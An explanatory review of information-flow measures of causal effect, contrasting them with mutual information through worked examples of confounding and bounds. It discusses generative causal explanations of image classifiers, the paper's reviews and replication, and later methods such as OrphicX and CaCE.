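O'Shaughnessy and colleagues ran experiments on two standard collections of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They trained a separate classifier for each task, a network with two convolutional layers (which look for local patterns) followed by two ordinary layers.

| Task | α factors | β factors | λ | Classifier's test accuracy |
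|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 8 | 1 | 7 | 0.05 | 99.6% |
| Digits 1, 4 and 9 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 99.6% |
| T-shirt, dress and coat | 2 | 4 | 0.05 | 95.2% |

In the first task, changing α opens or closes the loops that distinguish an 8 from a 3 and changes the classifier's output, while the slant and thickness of the strokes stay the same. Changing a β factor alters features such as thickness or rotation but not the output. In the second task, changing one of the α factors gradually extends the left branch of a 4 until it closes into the loop of a 9, while the stem stays in place.

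O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared their 3-and-8 results with those of four established methods, LIME, DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and L2X, all of which highlight the pixels or patches most relevant to the output. A highlighted region can't show whether the classifier responds to a loop or to the thickness of the stroke, because the same pixels make up both. The second NeurIPS reviewer did not accept this as a real comparison because the explanations come in different formats. The third reviewer added that generated samples are easy to read for 3s and 8s because everyone already knows how the two differ. The samples would probably help less, the reviewer said, when the user doesn't already know how the classes differ.

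The experimenters ran two quantitative tests on the clothing task. The first computed the information flow from each factor to the output, which was large for the α factors and small for the β factors. In the second, they used the encoder to estimate the factors of each picture in a validation set. They then replaced one factor with a random draw from the prior, generated the altered picture and checked whether the classifier still assigned the correct class. Accuracy fell substantially when they randomised an α factor and hardly at all when they randomised a β factor.

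The first test mainly shows that training succeeded, because the objective maximises information flow from α. The second is more independent because it starts from real pictures and measures accuracy, which is not part of the objective. It still relies on the same encoder and generator, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also report accuracy on pictures that passed through both with the factors unchanged. That figure shows how much accuracy is lost in reconstruction alone.

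### Does β really have no effect?

According to the paper, only interventions on α change the output. The first reviewer objected that Proposition 3 establishes this only for normally distributed data, and that it isn't guaranteed to hold for realistic classifiers.

In their response, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues explained that the linear case was meant to test the method under controlled conditions, and that the objective is not designed to minimise I(β;Y). The first point is reasonable, but the second in effect concedes the criticism. Training rewards an effect of α but does not directly penalise an effect of β. The equality between flow and mutual information still holds for α whether or not β also affects Y, but the method does not guarantee a clean division between factors that matter and factors that don't.

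In a particular case, however, a high I(α;Y) limits how much β can affect Y. For three classes, the uncertainty about Y is at most log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. In the clothing task, I(α;Y) reached 1.03 nats (units based on natural logarithms), or 1.486 bits. Knowing α therefore leaves at most 0.1 bits of uncertainty about Y for β to account for, so β's effect in this task is small. This bound doesn't assume normal distributions, but it is available only after training and is tight only if I(α;Y) is high.

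The appendix uses the same remainder to argue that the generator is powerful enough. The error rate of the best guess is at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits, so someone who knew only α would guess the classifier's output wrongly less than 5% of the time. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues conclude that the α factors explain at least 95% of the classifier's behaviour. This conclusion is too strong because the calculation covers only generated pictures, and the classifier may behave differently on real clothes that the generator reproduces badly.

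### The factor with more flow cost less accuracy

In the clothing results, α₂ had the higher information flow of the two α factors, but randomising α₁ reduced the classifier's accuracy more. The second reviewer asked why, and the authors did not address the question in their response.

The two tests can disagree without an error, because they measure different things. The flow from a single factor is an average over random values of all the others, while the accuracy test keeps the other factors at the values the encoder found for each picture. For example, if a classifier's output depended only on whether α₁ and α₂ had the same sign, each factor alone would have an information flow of 0 bits, since the output is equally likely to be either class until both signs are known. Yet randomising either factor would change the output for half of all pictures.

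The accuracy test also measures only whether the classifier gets the true class right, while information flow reflects any change in the class probabilities. It is unclear which of these differences produced the reversal in the clothing task. Either way, the ranking of factors by importance depends on the test, and the objective gives no reason to prefer one ranking to the other.

### Replication and later use

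Verhoeven and colleagues replicated the study for a course at the University of Amsterdam. The published code did not run at first, so they wrote their own. They reproduced the main results and extended the two quantitative tests from clothes to both sets of digits, where the α and β factors again separated. The findings on small images therefore do not depend on one implementation.

Their main reservation was how long training took. For the digits 3 and 8, the classifier trained in 71 seconds, an ordinary variational autoencoder in 5 minutes 24 seconds, and the full method in 34 minutes 25 seconds, 29 times as long as the classifier. Across the three picture tasks, adding the causal term made training take 4.7 to 6.4 times as long. Almost all of the extra time went into the 2,500 passes through the generator and classifier at each step (somewhat fewer for the digits 1, 4 and 9).

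Verhoeven and colleagues also tried the method on text, using a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative with 84% accuracy. The generator alone took more than five hours to train. Including the causal term from the start would have made training impractically slow, so they trained the generator first and then tried to add the causal term. This failed because the α factors never separated from the β factors. It's unclear how much this counts against the method, since text generators were hard to train at the time even without a causal term, and the two-stage training was a shortcut. They concluded that the method, as implemented, would probably work only for small datasets and simple classifiers.

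Reviewers had raised the same concern before publication. In the meta-review of the paper by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, the area chair wrote that it was unclear how the method would scale to a classifier that depends on many relevant factors. The fourth reviewer expected that explaining a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, would require a generator about as large as the classifier. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues responded by testing generators of different sizes, though still on Fashion-MNIST. With about 12,000 parameters in the autoencoder, α and β separated roughly as they should, but the generated clothes only loosely resembled the real ones. With about 324,000 parameters, both the separation and the pictures were good, so even tiny greyscale pictures of three kinds of clothing needed a reasonably capable generator.

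The original method also has difficulty with more classes. Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*, applied it to a classifier for the letters A to F. They found that a single factor turned an E into several other letters in succession, which told the user little about why the classifier had labeled it E. Their version still combines an information-flow term with a data term, but replaces the continuous α factors with on-off switches for parts of a letter. Its explanation for an E is that the letter has a bottom stroke (without it, the classifier would label it F), has a middle stroke (otherwise C) and has no right stroke (otherwise B). They also drop the assumption that the factors are independent.

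Lin, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *OrphicX*, applied the objective to graph neural networks, which classify networks of connected points such as the atoms in a molecule. They maximise the information flow from one group of latent factors to the prediction, together with a term for fidelity to the data. Two further terms keep the explanation small and make sure the part of the input it singles out yields nearly the same prediction as the whole. Because the properties of individual points act as a confounder in their causal graph, they compute the flow with a back-door adjustment instead of using mutual information. They tested the method on two artificial datasets and two collections of molecules, all standard small benchmarks.

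Other papers built on *Generative causal explanations* within two years, and *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, has a subsection on it. But the follow-up experiments were small, covering digits, letters, short reviews and small molecules. They provide no evidence that the method works on a large modern model, where the generator would be harder to train and each of the thousands of passes per step would take far more compute.

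## Where shared causes break the equality

The classifier method draws α and β separately, and the proof that flow equals mutual information needs that independence. The output depends on both groups of factors, through a probability p(y | α, β). Getting from there to the effect of α alone means averaging over β, and observing α and setting α call for different averages:

p(y | α) = Σ p(β | α) p(y | α, β)

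p(y | do(α)) = Σ p(β) p(y | α, β)

Both sums run over the values of β, and the second formula holds as long as α has no effect on β. The weights differ if β influences α, or if a third variable influences both. The mutual information I(α;Y) can then be larger than, smaller than, or coincidentally equal to the information flow I(α→Y).

### An effect that mutual information misses

The barometer example illustrated the familiar error, an association without an effect. The opposite error, an effect without an association, is just as easy to construct. Suppose α and β are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and agree in 90% of cases, and the probability that Y = 1 is 0.5 + 0.2α − 0.25β.

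| α | β | Share of cases | P(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Among the cases with α = +1, the output is 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.5. Among the cases with α = −1, the probability is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.05, which is also 0.5. So I(α;Y) = 0, although for either value of β, moving α from −1 to +1 raises this probability by 0.4.

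Suppose β causes α, or both have a common cause. Setting α to +1 then leaves β at +1 half the time, and the probability of Y = 1 becomes 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.7. Setting α to −1 makes it 0.3. The flow is 1 − h(0.3) = 0.119 bits. The observed mutual information between α and Y is zero, because α = +1 usually comes with β = +1, which lowers the probability of Y = 1 by just enough to cancel the effect of α.

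Now suppose that α causes β and the table stays the same. Setting α also changes β, so the weights in the interventional average are p(β | α). The probability of Y = 1 is 0.5 for either setting of α, so the flow is 0 and the equality holds again. α raises the output directly and lowers it through β, and these influences cancel in an experiment as they do in the records. α and β are as strongly dependent as before, but no back-door path leads into α, so finding them dependent does not show that the equality fails.

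The two numbers can also agree when the causal reading is wrong. With the coefficients changed to 0.14 for α and −0.35 for β, Y = 1 has probability 0.36 in the records when α = +1 and 0.64 when α = −1. In an experiment on α, the two probabilities are swapped. Mutual information and flow are both 0.057 bits, yet anyone relying on the records would choose the wrong value of α to make Y = 1 more likely. Mutual information measures how far apart the output distributions are, regardless of which value of α goes with which output. The causal reading requires p(y | α) and p(y | do(α)) to be the same for each α, which can fail even when mutual information equals flow.

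### Confounding between parts of an input

In the chain α → X → Y, α affects the output Y only through the input X, so there is no confounding for the picture as a whole. This does not necessarily hold for pieces of the picture.

Let α be a fair bit, and let the generator copy it into two features of the picture, X₁ and X₂. The classifier reads only X₂ and returns it as Y. Then

I(X₁;Y) = 1 bit, but I(X₁→Y) = 0

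The two features always match, so X₁ predicts the output perfectly, but changing X₁ alone does nothing. The latent variable α is the confounder, through the back-door path X₁ ← α → X₂ → Y. For the pair (X₁, X₂) together, flow and mutual information are both 1 bit, as they are for α. Merging the two features into one variable hides the path but doesn't remove it. Ranking features by mutual information would rank X₁ and X₂ equally, although only X₂ affects the output. The same can happen among the hidden states of a network.

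### Identical data, different flows

Ay and Polani use a diamond-shaped network to show the many ways the two quantities can differ. In this network, also used in the section on the proof, W is a fair bit, X and Y copy it, and Z is 1 if X and Y differ.

| Pair | Third variable | Mutual information, observing the third variable | Information flow, imposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | none | 1 bit | 0 |
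| X and Y | W | 0 | 0 |
| W and Z | Y | 0 | 1 bit |

X and Y share one bit of mutual information because W supplies that bit to both. Conditioning on W correctly removes this association, but conditioning on Y hides a real influence of W on Z. Conditioning on whatever other variables were recorded is therefore not a safe way to restore the equality.

They then keep the network and change how Z behaves. In the first version, Z copies X. In the second, Z copies X if X and Y agree and is a coin toss if they don't. X and Y always agree unless somebody intervenes, so both versions produce the same data, with a mutual information of 1 bit between X and Z. When Y is imposed, the flow from X to Z is 1 bit in the first version and 0.31 bits in the second. When Y is not imposed, the flows are 1 bit and 0.19 bits. Both versions fit the same causal graph, so in this case even a correct graph and unlimited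 observational data don't determine the flow.

In Ay and Polani's other pair of systems, two processes, X and Y, each hold one bit and start in opposite states, (0, 1) or (1, 0), equally often. In one system, each process copies the other's state at every step. In the other, each process ignores its neighbour and inverts its own state. Either way, an observer sees two opposite bits that both flip at every step, and Y's present state shares 1 bit with X's next state. Suppose an experimenter holds X fixed and sets Y at the first step. In the copying system, X's next state follows Y, so the flow is 1 bit. In the inverting system, setting Y has no effect on X's next state, so the flow is 0.

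As with the two barometer worlds, the two systems have the same joint distribution, so no formula applied to it can give the correct flow for both. Here even knowing the order of events doesn't help, since the order is also the same. Transfer entropy, a popular measure of how much one process adds to the prediction of another beyond what the other's own past provides, is 0 in both systems, so it misses the exchange that occurs in one of them.

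The same thing happens on a larger scale in cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off according to their own state and their neighbours'. For one such rule, *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* reports an average information flow of 0.523 bits from a cell to its right-hand neighbour, and a transfer entropy of 0.080 bits. In the regular background pattern, a cell's past almost completely predicts its next state, so transfer entropy is close to zero there, even though changing a neighbour would change that state. The paper treats both numbers as correct, because transfer entropy measures prediction and information flow measures causal effect.

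### Selected pictures and encoded pictures

Drawing α at random ensures that nothing upstream influences it, but discarding pictures afterwards can still make α and β dependent. Suppose a program sets α and β independently, each to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and generates the pictures. Somebody then deletes eight out of every nine pictures in which α and β disagree, because those look unnatural. In the remaining pictures, α and β agree 90% of the time. With the classifier from the masking example, the remaining data match that example's table exactly, so the mutual information is 0 while the flow is 0.119 bits.

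In the causal graph, α and β both have arrows into a variable that records whether a picture passed the filter. Analyzing only the pictures that passed means conditioning on that variable, which opens the path between α and β. A filter that depends only on α changes how often each value of α occurs but doesn't change p(y | α). A filter that depends on the output, such as one that discards pictures on which the classifier was undecided, usually changes p(y | α) even if α and β stay independent.

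Dependence can also come from the pictures themselves, as it did in the collection of red circles and blue squares. The autoencoder's prior treats the factors as independent, but in real photographs they may not be. If 90% of the red shapes are circles and 90% of the blue ones are squares, an encoder with one factor for colour and one for shape has to return correlated estimates.

The encoder can avoid the correlation by using two independent factors, one for colour and another for whether the shape is the usual one for that colour. But changing the "colour" factor alone then turns a red circle into a blue square. The equality holds for this factor, but its effect on the classifier is the combined effect of colour and shape.

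A generator trained on such a collection can produce a similar error. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) warn that a model trained on street scenes may add a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle, because the two often appear together.

### Adjusting for a recorded confounder

If β has been recorded and α does not affect it, the back-door formula corrects the estimate. In the masking example, the two probabilities for α = +1, one for each value of β, are 0.45 and 0.95. Weighting each by 0.5, the overall frequency of each value of β, and adding them gives 0.7. The same calculation for α = −1 gives 0.3, and putting both results into the definition of information flow gives the correct 0.119 bits.

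The adjustment relies heavily on rare cases. In a thousand records, about 450 have α = β = +1 and about 50 have α = +1 with β = −1, but the formula gives the two groups equal weight. As the agreement between α and β approaches 100%, the second group disappears, and the adjustment fails as it did for the perfect barometer. In the diamond network, X and Y never differ, so no adjustment can distinguish the version in which Z copies X from the version with the coin toss.

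Adjusting for the wrong variable also introduces error. In the masking example, if α causes β, the total flow from α to Y is 0, but an analyst who adjusted for β would report 0.119 bits because the adjustment removes the part of the effect that passes through β. The data are the same whichever way the arrow between α and β points, so the analyst needs to know the graph to decide whether to adjust.

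### Measuring the gap

How far observation misleads is itself something one can measure in bits. Maxim Raginsky, in *Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus*, compares the two distributions of the output directly:

Σ p(α) D( p(y | α) ‖ p(y | do(α)) )

This quantity is zero exactly when conditioning and intervening agree for every value of α that occurs. Raginsky shows that it generalises directed information, a measure from the theory of communication channels with feedback. Raginsky writes it with an arrow from the effect to the cause, the reverse of Ay and Polani's convention.

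In a chain A → B → C, the gap between the mutual information I(A;C) and the effect of an intervention is zero when one sets A and observes C. The gap equals I(A;C) when one instead sets C and observes A, because C has no effect on A. In a fork A ← B → C, it equals I(A;C) whichever end one sets. In a collider A → B ← C, A and C are independent and the gap is zero.

For the masking example, Raginsky's measure is 0.126 bits. This is close to the difference between flow and mutual information, 0.119 bits, but it is a different quantity. With the coefficients 0.14 and −0.35, the association in the records is the reverse of the intervention's effect. Flow and mutual information are equal in this case, so comparing them does not reveal the reversal, whereas Raginsky's measure is 0.232 bits.

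A conditional version of the measure yields the back-door criterion. If the cause doesn't affect a set of variables, and the gap vanishes among cases that have the same values of those variables, then adjusting for them gives the correct effect. This can't be tested from records alone, because the definition of the gap contains p(y | do(α)), which requires an experiment or a trusted graph to compute.

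### Bounds for a weak confounder

Often nobody recorded the confounder, but there is reason to think it weak. Geiger, Janzing and Schölkopf (2014), in *Estimating Causal Effects by Bounding Confounding*, turn such knowledge into limits on the effect. For a cause X, an effect Y and a confounder U, they show that

I(X→Y | do(U)) ≥ I(X;Y) − I(X;U)

The proof uses the fact that, in this graph, the flow that imposes U equals I(X;Y | U). Adding I(X;U) gives the information that X shares with U and Y together, which is at least as much as X shares with Y alone.

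Suppose the cause X and effect Y share 1 bit, and the confounder U has only 0.2 bits of entropy. U can't share more than its entropy with anything, so at least 0.8 bits must flow from X to Y when U is held fixed. This supports the common intuition that a weak common cause can't account for a near-perfect association. If Y always equals X, Y may copy X, or both may copy U, but they can both copy U only if U carries as much information as X does.

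This bound is no use when the observed association is small. In the masking example, it guarantees only that the flow is at least 0 − 0.531 bits. Their result that Raginsky's gap never exceeds I(X;U) is still somewhat informative there. For α and β, that limit is 0.531 bits, while the true gap is 0.126 bits. They also show that I(X;U) can be replaced by the strength of the arrow from the confounder to the effect, measured by how far the joint distribution moves when someone cuts that arrow and feeds the effect independent values of the confounder. This lowers the limit to 0.204 bits in the masking example.

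Jiang, Wei and Kocaoglu (2023), in *Approximate Causal Effect Identification under Weak Confounding*, put limits on the interventional probability itself. Their starting point is a pair of bounds by Tian and Pearl that assumes nothing about the confounder. Split the population into the cases that had X = x anyway and the rest. For the first group, the records already show what happens under x. For the rest nobody knows, and the share with outcome y could be anything from none to all. Hence

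P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

In the masking example, these bounds place the probability of Y = 1 between 0.25 and 0.75 for both settings of α. The true values, 0.7 and 0.3, lie within the bounds, but the bounds are also consistent with no effect.

The effect can reach either extreme only if the cases that received x would respond to x very differently from the others, and the confounder must account for that difference. Jiang and colleagues show that the mutual information between X and the outcome that Y would have under x cannot exceed the confounder's entropy. They add this as a constraint and compute the smallest and largest effects that satisfy it. These two bounds converge as the entropy goes to zero. The constraint narrows the range only when the entropy is below a threshold, which is 0.311 bits for α = +1 in the masking example. The confounder β in that example is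 a fair coin with an entropy of 1 bit, so the constraint does not narrow the range.

On real data, the gain can be enough to show whether an effect is positive or negative. Jiang and colleagues used a standard income dataset to ask whether being in a relationship raises the chance of earning more than 50,000 dollars among full-time workers with more than a high-school education. They treated age as the hidden confounder, split it at 65, and took its entropy, 0.12, as known.

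| | In a relationship | Not in a relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds without the entropy | 0.266 to 0.750 | 0.046 to 0.562 |
| Bounds with the entropy | 0.336 to 0.690 | 0.046 to 0.275 |

Taking the entropy into account separates the ranges, which otherwise overlap, so the effect must be positive. However, the effect might not be positive if age mattered in finer steps than "under 65" and "over 65", or if another confounder remained within the group.

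Someone also has to supply the confounder's entropy, which will usually be an expert's guess if nobody measured the confounder. Sometimes the confounder's distribution is available from a separate source, such as a census, even though no dataset links it to the cause and the effect. Li and Pearl (2021) derive bounds for that situation in *Bounds on Causal Effects and Application to High Dimensional Data*.

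Later work dispenses with knowledge of the confounder altogether. Jung and Kang (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding*, bound the gap between observing and intervening by the probability of the cause alone:

D( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | do(x)) ) ≤ log₂ ( 1 / P(x) )

Jung and Kang's bound follows from the same split that leads to Tian and Pearl's bounds. The cases that had X = x anyway make up a fraction P(x) of the population, so p(y | do(x)) is at least P(x) times p(y | x), and the ratio inside the logarithm, p(y | x) / p(y | do(x)), is at most 1/P(x). Averaging the logarithm of this limit over the observed distribution of X gives the entropy of X. Geiger and colleagues' limit, I(X;U), is never larger than this entropy, but it requires knowing something about U. Jung and Kang's bound doesn't require that, but it also doesn't tighten when the confounder is weak.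 For the masking example, it allows a gap of 1 bit, eight times the true gap.

### Confounded concepts in image classifiers

Goyal and colleagues measured how much confounding distorts explanations of real classifiers. Their causal concept effect is the classifier's average output when an intervention adds a concept to the image, minus its average output when an intervention removes the concept. This is an average causal effect, measured in probability rather than bits.

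Their simplest dataset consists of pictures of a single bar, which the classifier has to label as horizontal or vertical. In one version, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red. Recolouring a bar did not change the trained network's answer, so the effect of colour was zero. Suppose there are equally many bars of each kind, and a classifier reads orientation perfectly and ignores colour. Its output shares 0.531 bits with colour, the same amount as the barometer and the storm, but the flow from colour to output is again 0.

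They also built harder pictures by pasting an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, two scenes that classifiers easily confuse. Because they made the pictures themselves, they could produce each one with and without the concept and compute the true effect.

| Dataset | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | Estimate from a generator | Difference in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
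| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Scenes | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.23 |
| Scenes | 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.841 |

The last column compares the classifier's average output on pictures that happen to have the concept with its average on pictures that don't. It is too high in every row. Goyal and colleagues also tested TCAV, an established method that scores concepts using the network's internal activations. It gave colour a score of 0.76 in the first row, where colour has no effect. (TCAV scores are on a different scale, so the size of that error is hard to judge.)

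They trained a variational autoencoder that takes the class and the concept as extra inputs. Holding everything else fixed, they switched the concept on and off and compared the classifier's outputs. They did not use back-door adjustment because nobody can list everything that makes two concepts appear together in photographs. They also could not condition on the pixels, because the pixels are effects of the concept.

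The estimates depend a good deal on how the generator is used. Those in the table come from pictures generated from scratch. Encoding a real picture and regenerating it with the concept switched gave 0.30 instead of 0.58 for the bars with the strongest correlation, and 0.04 instead of 0.39 for the bars with shares of 99% and 50%. These errors are about as large as those from the records, but in the opposite direction.

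The photographs of faces had no true value to compare with, so the experimenters used a separate image-editing network as a stand-in. For blonde hair in the least biased data, it gave 0.049, against 0.057 from their generator and 0.152 from the records. This is weaker evidence, because the stand-in is also a learned generator and may share the same faults. For such cases, they suggest checking that a meaningless random label has almost no effect (it had 0.003 on coloured digits) and that the class label itself has a large one. A generator can pass both checks and still be wrong, but it is probably wrong if it fails either.

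The approach needs a label for every concept it tests. If users choose the method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, they do not need these labels, but they must work out what each factor means.

### A confounder inside the input

Drawing the latent factors independently is not enough for the equality to hold if they don't generate all of the input. In OrphicX, a method for explaining graph neural networks, the latent factors generate only the connections between points. The points' attributes, such as the type of each atom, come from the data and go straight into the network, so Lin and colleagues adjust for them.

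With the paper's settings, the adjusted estimate combines 25 values of the causal factors, 5 sets of attributes, 100 draws of the remaining factors and 2 graphs per draw, for a total of 25,000 graphs.

OrphicX also drops an independence assumption, but not the one between α and β. An earlier method by some of the same researchers judged the parts of a graph one at a time, as if they acted independently, whereas OrphicX generates the explanation as a whole. Its formula draws the latent factors other than the causal ones from their distribution given the causal factors and the attributes, which corresponds to p(β | α) rather than p(β). This is correct if the causal factors influence the remaining ones, or if the attributes account for all the dependence between the two groups. If the groups have some other common cause, the formula reintroduces confounding. The program may do better than the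 formula, because it takes the remaining factors from the encoder and allows them to come from a different graph than the causal factors.

Lin and colleagues tested how often a model's prediction stayed the same when it was given only the part of the graph in the explanation. On an artificial dataset with explanations limited to five connections, this happened in 82.4% of cases for OrphicX and in 59.5% to 67.6% for three earlier methods. With six connections, OrphicX reached 97.1% and the best of the others 94.1%. The methods differ in many ways besides the adjustment. Their ablations remove whole terms from the training objective, so they don't show how OrphicX would have done with plain mutual information.

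A noise test on a collection of molecules gives more direct evidence about causes, because adding noise to a factor is an intervention. The network's accuracy was 93.5% without noise. Strong noise in the factors labeled causal lowered it to 82.6%, while equally strong noise in the other factors lowered it only to 92.6%. Whatever the formula's faults, training put most of the influence on the prediction into the factors labeled causal.

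## What mutual information measures when the equality holds

If nothing confounds a cause and its effect, their mutual information equals the information flow, so it measures a causal effect. It can still be a poor measure of how much the cause matters. Mutual information averages over the settings of the cause, weighted by how often each occurs, and over everything else that influences the effect. Either average can bring the value close to zero for a cause that sometimes completely determines the outcome.

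### Rare causes

Suppose α is 1 in a share π of cases and 0 in the rest, and Y always copies α. Knowing α removes all uncertainty about Y, so I(α;Y) equals the entropy of α, which is h(π). The average causal effect (ACE) is the difference in the mean of Y between the two settings of α. For an outcome that is either 0 or 1,

ACE = P(Y = 1 | do(α = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(α = 0))

Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that the mechanism can produce under any choice of input frequencies.

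| Share of cases with α = 1 | Mutual information | Average causal effect | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.469 bits | 1 | 1 bit |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 1 | 1 bit |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 1 | 1 bit |

The mechanism is the same in every row, and only the mutual information changes. *Direct and Indirect Effects* uses a lottery to illustrate the difference between the average causal effect, which measures the effect of winning, and mutual information, which measures the effect of the lottery as a whole. Winning has a large effect on a person's monthly spending, so the average causal effect is large. But mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about whether a given person has won, and there is almost none because hardly anybody wins.

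Janzing and colleagues call mutual information the factual influence of a cause and channel capacity its potential influence. They prefer factual influence because capacity also depends on settings that rarely or never occur, whose effects are hard to estimate from sparse data. This reason is weaker for the classifier method, where a computer can generate as many pictures as needed for any setting of α.

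A third option is to use each setting equally often. The result is effective information, which *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) defines for a system that moves from state i to state j with probability pᵢⱼ. With N possible states,

EI = (1/N) Σ Σ pᵢⱼ log₂ [ N pᵢⱼ / Σ pₖⱼ ]

where the sum in the denominator runs over all starting states k. For the perfect copy this is 1 bit, the same as the capacity, but the two can differ. If Y is always 0 when α is 0 and a coin toss when α is 1, effective information is 0.311 bits. The capacity is 0.322 bits, which requires setting α to 1 in only 40% of trials.

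Effective information also depends on how finely someone lists the settings. A lamp switch with one "off" and one "on" position has an effective information of 1 bit. Adding a second "on" position that does the same thing lowers it to 0.918 bits, because the lamp is then on in two thirds of the trials. The capacity remains 1 bit, and mutual information under the usual frequencies also stays the same if the two "on" positions split the cases that the single one had.

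For an image classifier, the weighting by frequency can hide an important feature. Suppose 1% of pictures carry a watermark, and the classifier puts all of these in class 1. It sorts the rest by shape, with both shapes equally common and independent of the watermark. The mutual information with the output is 0.96 bits for shape and only 0.01 bits for the watermark, even though adding a watermark raises the probability of class 1 from 0.5 to 1.

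A setting that never occurs has no weight, so if α is always 0 unless someone intervenes, the information flow to Y is zero even if setting α to 1 would change Y completely. Ay and Polani therefore distinguish zero flow from causal independence, which requires that no setting of the cause changes the distribution of the effect, including settings that never arise without an intervention. They describe information flow as measuring the "visible" part of a causal effect. Causal independence always implies zero flow, but they prove the converse only if every setting of the imposed variable has positive probability. The example with α shows that the settings of the cause need positive probability too.

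### Causes that act only in combination

Let α and β be independent fair bits, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Whatever value someone gives α, Y is 1 half the time, because β is random. I(α;Y) is therefore 0, and so is the average causal effect. The capacity is also 0, because I(α;Y) stays 0 however often α is set to 1. But among cases with the same β, α determines Y, so I(α;Y | β) is 1 bit.

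The mutual information is zero only because β is a fair bit. If β equals 1 in 60% of cases, Y equals 1 in 60% of cases when α is set to 0 and in 40% when α is set to 1. The mutual information is then 0.029 bits, still a small fraction of the 1 bit that α provides about Y once β is known.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues considered four versions of their objective, which differ in how they treat such combinations. The joint version is I(α;Y), with all the α factors taken together. The separate version averages I(αᵢ;Y) over the individual factors αᵢ. Each also has a conditional form. The joint conditional version is I(α;Y | β), and the separate conditional version averages I(αᵢ;Y | all other factors). Their Proposition 4 relates these quantities. Writing "avg" for the average over the α factors,

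I(α;Y) = avg I(αᵢ;Y) + avg I(other α factors;Y | αᵢ)

avg I(αᵢ;Y | all other factors) = avg I(αᵢ;Y) + avg I(αᵢ;all other factors | Y)

The first line holds for any variables, but the second requires the factors to be independent. The last term in the second line is the dependence that knowing the output creates between independent factors, as in the auction example.

The table gives the four values in bits for two α factors and one β factor, all independent fair bits.

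| How the output arises | Joint | Separate | Joint conditional | Separate conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y copies α₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Y is the exclusive-or of α₁ and α₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y is the exclusive-or of α₁ and β | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the joint conditional version gives α full credit for an output that depends just as much on β, which is a disadvantage in a method meant to gather everything that matters into α. The joint version gives 0 and rises to 1 bit only if training moves the second bit from β into α, as in the row above.

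O'Shaughnessy and colleagues chose the joint version for a related reason. Conditioning on the other factors favours complicated interactions between them, which they saw no reason to expect among learned factors. They saw the interactions that the joint version encourages within α as an advantage, although they thought the separate version might make the factors easier to visualise. In their simulations of the linear classifier, all four versions peaked at the same factor directions. The choice therefore matters mainly for classifiers that combine several features.

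### The strength of an arrow

Janzing and colleagues measure the strength of individual arrows in a causal graph instead of the total effect of a variable. They begin with five postulates.

1. If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without those arrows still fits the joint distribution.
2. If the whole graph is X → Y, the strength of the arrow is I(X;Y).
3. The strength of an arrow into Y depends only on how Y responds to its parents and on the joint distribution of those parents.
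4. The strength of X → Y is at least the conditional mutual information of X and Y given the other parents of Y.
5. If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every subset of it.

They don't claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy these postulates.

Their own measure treats each arrow as a wire. Somebody cuts the wire from α to Y and feeds the open end with independent values, drawn with the frequencies that α usually has. The strength of the arrow is the relative entropy between the joint distribution before the cut and the one after it. If α and β are the only parents of Y,

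strength(α → Y) = Σ p(α, β, y) log₂ [ p(y | α, β) / Σ p(α′) p(y | α′, β) ]

They illustrate the cut with a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also the most likely to ask for it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or intention. The strength of the arrow measures how much this changes the probability of infection for people of a given age and intention.

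In the exclusive-or example, α and β together determine Y before the cut. After the cut, Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability for every combination of α and β. Each logarithm is therefore log₂(1/0.5), so the strength is 1 bit. In general, Janzing and colleagues show that for independent causes the strength of an arrow equals the conditional mutual information. If the generator and the classifier count as one mechanism, with α and β as the direct causes of Y, the strength of the arrow from α is therefore I(α;Y | β), the joint conditional version above.

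If the causes are dependent, the strength can be greater than the conditional mutual information. Suppose α is an exact copy of a fair bit β and Y is still their exclusive-or. Then Y is always 0, so I(α;Y | β) is 0. Cutting the arrow from α would make Y equal to 1 half the time, so the arrow's strength is 1 bit.

### The case against information flow

Janzing and colleagues argue that information flow gives unsatisfactory values for the exclusive-or. For example, suppose α and β are fair bits that agree in 90% of cases, and Y is their exclusive-or. The joint distribution is the same whether β influences α or α influences β.

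| Measure | If β influences α | If α influences β |
|---|---|---|
| Flow from α to Y | 0 | 0 |
| Flow from α to Y, imposing β | 0.469 bits | 1 bit |
| Strength of the arrow from α to Y | 1 bit | 1 bit |

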